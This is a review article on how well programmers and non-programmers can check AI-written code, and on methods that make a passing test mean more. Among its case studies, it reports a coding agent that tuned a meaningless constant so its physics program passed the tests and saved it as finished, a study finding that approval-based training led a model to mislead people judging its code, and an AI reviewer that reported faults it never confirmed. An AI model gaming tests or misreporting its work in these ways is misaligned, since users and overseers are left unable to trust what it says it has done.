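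On the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 people who used Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of the 22 who didn't use it. Again, no program in either group was fully secure, and Copilot had no significant effect on any type of mistake.

Copilot didn't make the developers noticeably more confident either. On the connection task, 64% of those who used it agreed that they had solved the task securely, compared with 77% of those who worked without it. On the Gmail task, the figures were reversed. Across both tasks, 31 of 44 answers in each condition agreed that the solution was secure, so the developers were overconfident with or without AI.

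However, the tasks were too hard to show much about relative security, because the assistant can't raise the failure rate if everybody fails without it. It could still have added particular mistakes, but it didn't do so to any significant degree.

The design of the assistant may matter too. Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025), in *HiLDe*, gave 18 people tasks from the earlier experiments, including the directory task. Each person worked both with an ordinary assistant and with one that highlights important choices in its code and explains the alternatives. For instance, it might show that its method for protecting passwords is weaker than another. People left significantly fewer vulnerabilities in their code with the second assistant, but nobody worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether either assistant was better than none.

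No published study seems to have repeated Perry's tasks with a current model and a group working without AI. The newer experiments used different tasks and models weaker than today's, and they tested assistants more than agents that build whole features. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*, call the findings in this field "fragmented" and say researchers have no standard way to make such comparisons. Perry's result is better understood as a finding about one assistant in 2022, but some papers still present it as a general fact about developers. *SWE-chat*, for example, cites it in the present tense when discussing coding agents from 2026.

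### From writing to review

An assistant may change when people think about security even if the final code is no worse. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about this, then watched 14 of them work with a coding agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers could choose to add a feature, start a new project or fix a bug, and none of the task descriptions mentioned security.

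Someone who writes code by hand has to decide, for example, how the program will identify the user making a request, which gives them a chance to think about impostors. An engineer who asks an agent for the same feature sees the decision only afterwards, in finished code that appears to work. The researchers conclude that attention to security moves from writing to review, where it competes with time pressure. Several participants said they review code less strictly when it is only for internal or experimental use.

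All 14 participants left security requirements out of their first request, though they had just discussed security in an interview. (One passage of the paper gives the figure as 12 of the 14.) The agent may not ask about security either. In the real coding sessions recorded in *SWE-chat*, agents such as Claude Code asked a clarifying question in only 3% of turns.

Two of the 14 found security problems that the task hadn't pointed out. One engineer, while adding a feature that lets users edit their profiles, noticed that the agent's code took the user's identity from the request, so anybody could edit another person's profile by sending that person's ID. Using the feature normally would never have revealed this. The other engineer asked the agent after finishing his task whether any security concerns remained, and it described a way to overload the server, which he hadn't considered. The remaining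 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

These engineers reported only moderate trust in the agent. Most rated it between 4 and 7 out of 10, and several compared the agent to a junior colleague whose work needs checking. But one admitted that with AI tools, "security considerations take a backseat in my head". *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) describes an earlier study with a similar mismatch, in which developers distrusted the security of AI-written code but rarely found problems in it. Developers who doubt the assistant in general may therefore still not check the particular line that contains a security flaw.

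Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI predicted who would find a problem, though two successes are too few to establish a pattern. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much thought the engineers would have given to security if they had written the code by hand. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, the developers who worked without Copilot knew the researchers would assess security, and none wrote a fully secure program either.

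## Can people who do not program tell whether AI-written code is right?

Many people in those experiments missed faults in the code they accepted, even though they could read it. Non-programmers have to judge a program by its behavior, the AI system's statements about it and their knowledge of their own work.

### What vibe coders report doing

In February 2026, Fawzy and colleagues asked 162 vibe coders how they check their code. A third were non-programmers, a third novices who had done some coursework or small projects, and a third professionals. They rated a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives each group's median, or middle, answer to seven of the statements.

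| Statement | Non-programmers | Novices | Professionals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "AI-generated code looks correct but hides deeper problems" | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| "Vibe-coded code is often fragile or error-prone" | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| "I run AI-generated code without checking it first" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "I usually run the code once to see if it works" | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "I test or review AI-generated code carefully before using it" | 4 | 4 | 4 |
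| "If an error occurs, I reprompt instead of manually debugging" | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| "Sometimes I give up on debugging because I can't understand the AI's code" | 4 | 3 | 2 |

All three groups were about equally wary of AI-written code, and the differences in the first five rows are small enough to be due to chance. Non-programmers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI again when something broke, and more likely than either other group to give up because they couldn't understand the code. These differences are modest, with group membership accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers about asking again and 7% in answers about giving up.

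Survey respondents also reported how often they check AI-written code before using it. About 45% of professionals answered "always". Some non-programmers answered "never", but nobody in the other two groups did.

These are self-reports, and people may overstate how careful they are. The statements also don't define what counts as a check. In every group, the typical participant agreed both that they test or review the code carefully and that they run it once to see if it works. A professional who agrees may mean reading every changed line, while the club treasurer may mean glancing down the list of members.

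Vibe coding alone doesn't seem to teach people to check code. People who spent more hours a week coding without AI checked more often, but those who had been vibe coding for longer, or did more of it each week, didn't. Once the researchers accounted for how much people used AI tools and how much they coded without them, group membership no longer predicted the answers. The effects of group and hours are hard to separate, though, because 46% of the non-programmers never coded without AI, while about half of the professionals did so for 11 hours a week or more.

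Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026), in *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, examined 335 GitHub projects whose owners describe them as vibe-coded. About 53% contained tests, compared with around 90% of popular projects. The share rose from 43% in 2025 to 57% in 2026. Popular projects are a demanding comparison, though, and the counts don't show whether the owners could program or had ever looked at the tests, which a coding agent may have added unasked.

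Scientists who write code for their research also check it mainly by running it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), scientists mentioned running the code in 53% of their accounts of using an assistant, and automated tests in only 3%. How they checked the code varied little with programming experience.

### Marketing professionals look for flaws

Someone who checks carefully may still not recognise a flaw. Virk and Liu (2025) tested this in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* with ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had a degree and used marketing data at least monthly, but none had professional programming or data science experience.

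The researchers gave an AI system eight questions about 27 weeks of sales and marketing figures for a made-up television company. It wrote and ran code to answer each one, then explained its method and results in plain language. Participants read the explanation, restated the method in their own words and listed anything wrong or missing. Every task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants earned $8, and the three best performers also earned a $6 bonus.

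Every answer had at least one flaw, and there was no flaw that the participants found consistently. All ten participants missed some flaws that the researchers call safety-critical, meaning that a business could make a bad decision if nobody noticed them. The table shows four flaws of various kinds.

| Question for the AI | Flaw in its answer | Participants who noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much would sales rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200? | It tried only $1,000 | 5 of 10 |
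| Why do sales peak suddenly on certain dates? | It ignored holidays | Fewer than half |
| What levels of advertising, price and so on would maximise sales? | It never considered going beyond past levels | None |
| Which new variables would help to predict sales? | It left out some that it should have added | None |

The pricing flaw is the easiest to explain. The AI worked out the expected sales at $1,000 and reported the increase over the average. If the company would sell more at $850, that answer doesn't help whoever sets the price. Participants could have noticed this without knowing statistics, by comparing the question with what the AI did, but half of them missed it.

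Virk and Liu suspected that people overlooked the AI's choices because long paragraphs hid them. They gave 18 new participants explanations divided into clear steps, and for half of the tasks they added two alternatives to each step. With the steps alone, 8 of 9 people noticed the single price. When alternatives were added, only 4 of 9 did, perhaps because the alternatives were often technical and distracted people from a simple flaw. The samples are too small to establish either effect. Even if the layout made no difference, a gap as wide as the one between 5 of 10 with paragraphs and 8 of 9 with steps would occur about one time in seven. The clearer steps didn't help much with any other flaw.

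Participants often discussed a method in general terms without examining its details. In a task about choosing a model to predict sales, a marketing associate approved of the AI's plan to compare two methods. The AI had reported that the better one had a "mean squared error" of about 134 million, a figure of little use to a manager. The square root, about 11,600, is roughly the size of a typical mistake, but someone who doesn't know the normal weekly sales can't judge whether that is large. A chief marketing officer did object that "we're just supposed to trust the results". Some other objections were mistaken, such as one manager's view that the AI should have set aside more data for testing the model than for building it.

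People noticed faulty steps more often than missing ones. A lack of programming skill can't fully explain what they missed, since the programmers who judged AI-written assertions accepted about half of the wrong ones.

The participants only read explanations and couldn't run or test anything, so the study doesn't show how well they would do with a working program. With one, somebody could have typed in a price of $850 to see what happened. The company was also invented, so nobody could compare the answers with their memory of last December's sales. In other ways the test was easier than real life, because participants got a warning with every answer and a bonus for finding faults, which few users get. No data analysts did the same tasks, so the results don't show how much training would have helped. The AI was Llama 3.1, which is long out of date.

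### When people run the program themselves

No controlled experiment seems to have had non-programmers run an AI-written program themselves and look for its faults. The closest is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), but all 36 of its participants knew some Python. Even the six who called themselves beginners could read and write simple scripts.

Each participant used a coding agent for six small tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained a planted fault that the built-in checks didn't catch. Participants were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, they could read it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

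Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. Beginners succeeded 17% of the time, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Six beginners are too few for a firm estimate, but the trend suggests that people who can't program at all would do even worse. Previous experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which fits what vibe coders said about checking.

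One task was to add up a member's charges, some of which the business had refunded or cancelled. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. For example, a £50 charge followed by a £50 refund should leave a balance of zero, but the program would have shown £50. Neither the example that came with the task nor a test with a cancelled charge revealed this. People caught this fault in 75% of attempts, compared with 8% for the hardest fault.

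The table shows how far people got in the 71 attempts.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it |
| --- | --- |
| Did some checking beyond the built-in checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults in a less targeted way. Most people did check, but many only ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five attempts, the person had the evidence but didn't understand what it meant. The hard part was thinking of the rule that might have failed, but a non-programmer could have thought of the refund test without reading any code, so the experiment also gives some reason for hope.

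Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. In 79% of the attempts in which they missed the fault, they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Perry's participants had also often felt sure of insecure answers. Halfway through this study, participants learned their results for the first three programs. Their success rate then rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

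Training a model to win approval can make its mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on a stand-in for human approval raised evaluators' error rate in judging code from 31.3% to 45.7%.

Some individual non-programmers have reported success. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman with no software background who built an app for managing school trips. She wrote the specification, tested the app and had the AI correct the bugs she found. The case study concludes that non-programmers can get the apps they need without expert help, although the AI still makes significant mistakes. Her testing caught some of these mistakes, but it can't show how many she missed.

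### Evidence from spreadsheets

Non-programmers were writing spreadsheets long before they could ask an AI system for a program. Each formula in a spreadsheet is an instruction, so a budget with a few hundred formulas is a program, and its author usually checks it by looking at the results. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews the research on how well this works.

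In 14 laboratory studies with 967 people, an average of 3.9% of cells contained an error. Inspections of professional code find similar rates per line, so the authors weren't unusually careless. But one wrong cell can spoil every total that depends on it. If each of N cells has an independent chance e of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

$$1-(1-e)^N$$

If each cell has a 3.9% chance of containing an error, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 63% in a spreadsheet with 25 cells and 98% in one with 100. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000), an earlier review, lists experiments in which most spreadsheets had 25 to 50 cells and 51% contained errors. This is a little better than the calculation predicts, probably because mistakes cluster in some people's work.

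Spreadsheets in everyday business use contain errors too. Inspectors who spent several days on each spreadsheet found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets. As with AI-written code, the share found to have errors depends on how they are checked. It was only 24% across all 367 spreadsheets in the audits covered by the earlier review, partly because the largest study counted only errors that led to extra tax.

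People who inspect a spreadsheet cell by cell miss many of its errors. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, they found an average of 60% of the errors. In one of these experiments, experienced developers looked for 14 planted errors. Half of the errors were each found by fewer than 40% of the developers, and nobody found all 14. Omissions are especially hard to detect, and the marketing professionals also had trouble detecting missing steps.

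Spreadsheet authors are also far too confident. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, asked students to build a two-year income forecast from a written description. Those who worked alone estimated, on average, an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% of them had. When Panko later showed one class the results and asked who thought they were among the few with a correct spreadsheet, well over half raised their hands.

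In a second experiment, people put their chance of making an error at 49% on average before starting and 38% afterwards. Panko attributes this rise in confidence to people finding and fixing some mistakes along the way, which makes them feel they are good at finding mistakes. A vibe coder who has just guided an AI system through six repairs may feel the same.

Half of the students in this experiment learned before they started how many people had failed the same tasks. Of those who got this warning, 25% built both spreadsheets correctly, compared with 7% of the others. That is about seven students against two, so the difference could be due to chance. Most of the warned students still made errors.

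These results give some evidence about how people check for mistakes, but they don't show how often AI-written code is wrong, because people made the mistakes. Spreadsheet authors had written the formulas themselves and could click on any cell to see how it worked, so they had a considerable advantage over somebody who can't read the program.

### What knowing the subject adds

A non-programmer may know more than any programmer about what the software is for. The owner of a bicycle hire shop with 30 bicycles knows that the shop can't have taken £64,400 in July, so she would notice an extra zero at once. She also knows that bank holidays are busy and that customers pay for late returns.

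Someone who knows what a program should do can see many of the faults in AI-written software. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems each build four web applications, then compared the results with expectations they had written beforehand. They found 23 failures in software that ran and often looked finished. For example, the picture galleries saved a user's favourites by position, so after the page reloaded, the favourites were different pictures. In the workshop schedules, each speaker could have only one slot, but this rule disappeared after a later request let several speakers share a slot. A user can notice these faults without programming, but has to reload the page or try an old rule again after asking for something new. The researchers did the checking themselves, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary users would notice.

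*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) gives a much stronger example of what expertise can catch. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised a coding agent as it wrote a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. The tests compared the program's nine outputs with those of an established program. Near the end, two outputs were still wrong by 1–2%. The agent tried different values for a correction factor, found that 0.27 brought all nine within 1%, and saved this version as finished. Nguyen asked what the number stood for in the theory, and it had no meaning there. The agent had tuned it to the one set of conditions in the test, and the predictions would have been wrong under others. The program then passed all the tests with a correct formula and no tuned number.

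Specific knowledge also helped more than general doubt. The agent had earlier spent 33 of the project's 57 sessions adjusting a design that could not work. Nguyen asked it to reconsider the design, but it defended its choice and carried on. It rebuilt that part in one session after Nguyen named the physical effect the design left out. A non-programmer who keeps replying "it's still wrong" may therefore make much less progress than one who can say which rule the program has broken.

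But Nguyen is an expert who could see how the program reached its results. Someone who saw only the nine outputs would have had no reason to question 0.27. Likewise, the shop owner can tell from experience that a July total is absurd, but not that deposits have inflated it, which is the oracle problem again. For this reason, Panko compares checking whether a spreadsheet's results look reasonable to treating a cold with whiskey, a popular remedy that does little good. He still recommends doing it, along with other checks.

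People also don't always apply what they know. The marketing professionals must have known that holidays affect sales, yet most didn't notice that the AI had left holidays out. Virk and Liu think the main difficulty is applying familiar knowledge to an unfamiliar technical explanation. Somebody who looks at a sales chart and wonders whether the December figures make sense may do better than somebody who reads about the statistics behind it.

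Domain knowledge is least useful for checking the parts of a program that have no visible output. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026), an operator without formal software training used coding agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice. She could try out a new page on a private copy of the system and judge whether it behaved as she wanted, which worked well. But she depended on other software to check whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished, because she couldn't see this herself.

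That software misled her several times. Some monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report on the system's checks calculated its pass rate only from those that returned a result, so it would have shown 100% if eight of ten checks had passed and the other two had never run.

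## What makes a pass worth more to someone who cannot read the code?

Someone who can't read a program can still decide what to run it on, what to compare its results with and whom to ask for a second opinion. A further check makes a pass worth more only if it can catch wrong programs that earlier checks missed. The easiest check needs little more than old records, and the most demanding needs a specification precise enough for a mathematical proof.

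### Rerun past cases with known answers

The club treasurer has membership lists from the last five years, which members have seen and corrected. She can run the program on the payment records for those years and compare its lists with the old ones. The bicycle shop owner can do the same with old bills. The treasurer should include awkward cases, such as a member who left and rejoined. She should also withhold some cases from the AI system, which might otherwise fit the program to the expected answers. She should rerun all the cases after every change, because a repair can break something else.

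This check catches badly broken programs but can miss rare faults. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had coding agents attempt the same program 69 times and tried each result on 200 random cases with known answers. Twenty-one attempts failed, mostly because the agent delivered no program or one that crashed at once. The other 48 passed all 200 cases, but 21 of those 48 then failed on at least one of a million new cases. The worst failed about once in 96 cases, so it had a 12% chance of passing the first 200. Most of the other 20 failed a few hundred times in a million, and 200 random cases will usually miss a fault that rare.

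Old records also leave out anything that hasn't happened yet, such as a new type of membership. And they can be wrong, so if the program disagrees with old lists that came from a spreadsheet, the error may be in the spreadsheet.

### State rules that every output must obey

A user who doesn't know the right answer may still know rules it must obey, which testers call properties. This table lists five properties for the function that returns the common elements of two lists, each with a wrong program that breaks it.

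| Property | A wrong program that breaks it |
| --- | --- |
| The output is in ascending order | ChatGPT's answer, which returned [8, 1, 6] |
| Nothing appears twice | One that returns [1, 1] for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] |
| Every item returned is in both lists | One that returns everything in the first list |
| Every item in both lists is returned | One that always returns an empty list |
| Swapping the two lists changes nothing | One that returns everything in the first list |

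The last property follows from the other four, but a tester checks it by comparing two runs. The tester changes the input in a known way between runs and checks whether the output changes as it should, without needing to know the right output for either run. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) describes this method, called metamorphic testing, as a response to the oracle problem.

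The shop owner could have found the error in her July takings of £6,440 this way. She knows that a refundable deposit isn't income, so recording one more deposit of £100 should leave the takings unchanged. If the total rises to £6,540, the tool is wrong, whatever the true figure is.

Some rules expose errors that others miss. Her tool also charged a 2.5-hour hire as two hours, when it should have rounded up to three. The rule "one more hour adds £10" exposes this error, but "a longer hire never costs less" doesn't, because the tool charges £20 for both 1.5 and 2.5 hours.

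She can try a few such cases by hand, but a tool can try many more. In property-based testing, a person or an AI system writes the property as code, and a tool such as Hypothesis (for Python) generates inputs and checks the property on each. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default and reduces any failing input to a smaller one that still fails and is easier to understand. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that one well-chosen metamorphic rule can generate millions of test cases.

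The inputs still have to be suitable. If a generator draws two lists of five numbers at random from 1 to 1,000,000, they will share a number only about once in 40,000 tries, so the correct answer in nearly every test of the common-elements function will be an empty list. Drawing from 1 to 10 solves this. With suitable inputs, a long run may add little. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, planted faults in programs and found that 76% of the faults the property tests caught were caught within the first 20 inputs.

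Property-based tests work best alongside ordinary example-based tests. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 4 Sonnet to write both kinds of test for 16 HumanEval reference solutions with faults that only an extended test suite had revealed. Each kind caught 11 of the faults and together they caught 13, so three escaped both. The researchers had first discarded incorrect tests, which a non-programmer couldn't easily do.

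AI-written properties can also find faults in large, mature programs. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, used a coding agent to test ten such programs, including the database PostgreSQL, and filed 180 bug reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of these bugs. The programs' maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136 reports and rejected 3, and most of the rest await an answer. However, when the agent's makers had earlier reviewed 50 of its more promising alarms, they judged only 28 to be real bugs.

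About 78% of the tests in the ten-program study took their property from the program's documentation. The shop owner has no documentation, so she has to supply the rules herself, and an AI system that invents them for her may choose badly. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, reports that AI-written properties are often wrong, or trivial, such as a check that a function returns the right type of value. Even a sensible property can be too weak. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a test that checks only whether a sorted list is in order. A program that loses half the items would pass it. If nobody states a rule, such as the charge for late returns, the tool won't test it, however many inputs it generates.

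### Have a second program written and compare

Another way to test a program without known answers is to have a second program written from the same description, run both on the same inputs and compare the results. The treasurer would start a new conversation, preferably with an AI system from another company, and not show it the first program. If the two lists differ, either one of the programs is wrong or her description can be read in two ways, and she needs to examine only the cases where they differ. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both programs may make the same mistake.

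Engineers proposed this method decades ago for systems where working out the right output by hand took a lot of work. They argued that two separately written programs were unlikely to contain identical faults. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each independently wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program passed 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran every program on a million more.

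The programs were very reliable individually, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the published rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. About half of all the faults occurred in more than one program, and programs from different universities failed on the same inputs.

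One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but at least two students checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. They didn't blame the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment.

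Coding agents behave similarly. Ron and colleagues reran the 1986 experiment by having agents write the same interceptor program and testing the results on a million new cases. The 48 admitted programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

The most common fault was a mistake in geometry. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a flat triangle, that circle is much larger than necessary. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius were 8, the faulty program would wrongly report that the points don't fit. Programs in all three languages had this fault.

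The published counts also show how well a comparison would have worked. Suppose a user has one of the 21 faulty programs and compares it with another of the 48, chosen at random. About one time in four, the second program fails on exactly the same inputs, and the comparison will probably reveal nothing. Otherwise, the two disagree on at least one input. If a fault affects 419 inputs in a million, the user needs about 7,150 random inputs for a 95% chance of hitting it, but the computer can run these unattended because nobody has to know the correct outputs.

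This was only one task. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied 224 programming-contest problems and twelve AI models, all now well behind the best. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then measured how often the others failed on the same inputs. In 66% of pairs, the overlap was significantly greater than chance. This rose to 72% on edge cases, where a user most needs a second opinion.

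They also took a majority vote among several programs, which raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The gain with three programs was 43% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently, and only 27% when all three came from the same model. Using different models helped more than asking a model for an unconventional solution, which made almost no difference. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) had similarly concluded that minor changes in human programmers' working conditions seemed unlikely to prevent many shared faults.

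Taking a majority vote among several programs can still be worthwhile. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, a single program failed on an average of 387 inputs in a million, compared with 131 for a group of three. Most of the improvement came from outvoting the one very bad program. When two of the three programs shared a fault, their wrong answer won the vote, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

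### Answer questions about what the program should do

When two programs disagree because the description can be read two ways, only the user can say which reading is meant. Some tools therefore write several candidate programs, find an input for which their outputs differ, and ask the user which output is right. If the shop owner asked for "every tenth hire free", for example, the tool could show her a customer who has paid for nine hires and ask whether the next one costs £10 or nothing. Her answer rules out every program that gives a different price. If each question halves the number of candidates, three questions are enough to choose among eight.

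Tanaka and colleagues describe an early tool of this kind, TiCoder, by Fakhoury and colleagues. It suggests test cases, and the user picks those that match what they want. On benchmarks, it improved pass@1 by 45.97% on average, but the user was simulated and always answered correctly. In a user study, 15 programmers were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly with TiCoder than without it.

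Ferdowsi and colleagues tested another approach, live programming, with 17 participants in 2024. Their editor continuously displayed the values inside a program as it ran. This made it easier to check code by running it, and it reduced both trust in wrong code and distrust of correct code. Both studies were small and used old models, and their participants could program. HiLDe, a later assistant that highlights important choices in its code, follows a similar idea, but its users were also programmers.

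These tools probably suit non-programmers well, because they can answer a question about one customer's bill without knowing any code. But coding agents rarely ask questions unprompted, so the owner may have to request them: "Before you start, give me five cases where my description allows more than one result, and ask me which I want."

The questions can cover only differences among the tool's candidate programs. If every candidate program charges for the hours booked and ignores late returns, no question about late returns will arise. A user can also answer wrongly, and the tool will then discard the correct program.

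### Ask another AI system to review the code

An AI system can read the code that the user can't, but early models often accepted wrong programs and rejected correct ones. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) found that the best reviewer, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half of the wrong programs. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) found that GPT-4o recognized only 52% of HumanEval's reference solutions as correct. When they also asked it to explain its verdict and fix any fault, the figure fell to 11%.

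*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated a later version of Jin and Chen's study. Six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewed short Python and Java programs against written requirements. The table shows what the results would mean for 100 programs, 10 of which are wrong.

| Result | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
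| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong programs caught, out of 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Correct programs rejected, out of 90 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Proposed fixes that pass the tests | Not requested | 9.2 |

Asking for an explanation still causes more false alarms, but far fewer than before. According to the AI judges Farrag used, 99.5% of the explanations for wrong programs identified the real fault.

Nearly all of the wrong programs behind the 99% detection rate had failed a test suite, but a user who asks for a review after the tests have passed needs it to find faults that the tests missed. Farrag's data include some of these faults, because 79 of the supposedly correct programs failed on permitted inputs, many of them only on very large numbers. Judging by the published counts, the reviewers rejected these programs about 60% of the time when asked for an explanation and a fix. The true rate for such faults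 is probably lower, since Farrag searched for them mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected. An AI review can therefore make a pass worth a good deal more, but it may well miss a fault that the tests also missed.

False alarms can do harm if the user accepts every proposed fix. If 10 of every 100 programs are wrong, about a third of the rejections in the right-hand column are of correct code. When reviewers tried to fix programs that were already correct, 29% of the edited versions failed a test or didn't run.

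A non-programmer can guard against false alarms by asking the reviewer for a specific input on which the program fails, along with the correct output, and running the program on that input before accepting any change. In one review, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a function meant to find the largest number that divides two others exactly. Its trace for 35 and 21 showed the function repeatedly calling itself with the same numbers. Anyone could run that case and see that no answer appears. If the program handles the reviewer's example correctly, the alarm may be false.

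A reviewer with access to a computer may not have done this. Farrag also tried a coding agent running GPT-6.2 Astra, which caught all 157 wrong programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct. It used commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it ran only its own rewritten version of the program, so it did not confirm the fault it reported.

The reviewers compared each program with a written requirement. A reviewer given the shop owner's description can find code that contradicts it, but cannot reliably know about late returns.

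### Prove that the program meets its specification

A formal proof covers every permitted input at once. The first step is to state the specification exactly. For the common-elements function, the output must be in ascending order with no repeats, and for all lists a and b and every number x:

$$x \in \text{common}(a,b) \iff x \in a \text{ and } x \in b$$

The symbol in the middle means "exactly when". Suppose the program is the single line `return sorted(set(a) & set(b))`. The expression `set(a) & set(b)` keeps the numbers that are in both lists, once each. The function `sorted` puts them in ascending order without adding or removing any, so the result meets the specification. This argument doesn't depend on which numbers the lists contain, so it holds for lists that nobody has tried, including those with an 8 in them.

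For a larger program, somebody writes the proof in a formal language, and a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before. An AI system can write the proof, and nobody has to trust the system, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker only has to check the proof it receives, not find one for every program.

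A proof shows that code meets its specification, so the remaining question is whether the specification is right. The assertion that Kaufman and colleagues used as the correct one for this task requires every returned item to be in both lists and the output to be sorted without repeats. Every right answer meets these requirements, but so does an empty list, because the assertion doesn't require every shared item to appear. A proof checker would therefore rightly accept a proof that a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification on every input.

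Another AI-written rule from their paper is too weak and also wrong. The function it checks should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The rule tests only "yes" answers, so a program that always answered "no" would satisfy it. It also ignores pairs of equal numbers, so it would reject the right answer for a list that contains the same number twice and no other close pair.

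The treasurer can't spot such gaps by reading a formula, and even programmers recognized only about half of the wrong assertions. But she can test the specification with outputs she knows are wrong. She might ask the AI system to show that the specification rejects lists that are out of order, repeat a member, omit a member or are empty. This is mutation testing applied to the specification, and it reveals rules that are too weak but not rules she forgot to mention.

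A proof also depends on assumptions. The argument above holds only if Python's `set` and `sorted` behave as documented and the program receives the right lists. It covers speed and security only if the specification does. Proofs usually take far more effort than tests, so they make most sense for a small component that a great deal depends on.

### Match the checks to the stakes

How much checking a program needs depends on what happens when it fails. A pass is worth most when someone would notice an error and could undo it, and least when an attacker may be looking for one. The table is a practical guide based on these distinctions, not a standard.

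| Use | Reasonable checks |
| --- | --- |
| A single list or chart that its user will read closely | A successful run and a few known answers |
| A weekly tool whose mistakes people would notice and could correct | Past cases and several properties, rerun after every change |
| Bills, wages or certificates that nobody checks one by one | The same, plus a second program, an AI review and regular checks by hand |
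| Anything that strangers can reach or that holds private data | All of these, plus a security review by an expert before launch |
| Anything whose failure could injure someone | Specialist engineers and the safety rules for that field |

A rough calculation can help with the middle rows. Suppose the bicycle shop sends out 2,000 bills a year, and the owner has checked 300 typical ones without finding an error. By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 1%, or 20 wrong bills a year. If a typical error costs her £10, that is at most about £200 a year, so paying an expert £1,000 to read the pricing code would be hard to justify. But the 300 correct bills are no evidence against a leak of her customers' addresses, which could cost her far more than £200.

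Limiting what the program can do helps even if every check has missed the fault. The shop's archive importer could overwrite the home page only because it had permission to write in the website's folder. The treasurer can give her program a copy of the membership records and have it prepare emails for her to send. A program that only needs to read a bank statement shouldn't hold a password that can make payments. The shop owner can also leave card payments and sign-in to established services, so that her own code never handles card numbers or passwords.

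Automatic security checks are useful for anything that strangers can reach, but they don't replace an expert. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that 29.2% of the working programs by four openly available models failed a security test. Al Mamun and Uddin then built a system that looks up likely weaknesses in a public catalogue and writes both functional and security tests before any code exists. It accepts a repair only if the program does better on one kind of test and no worse on the other, because a careless security fix can break the program. One model, for example, blocked an attack on a website's language setting but also rejected visitors who listed more than one language.

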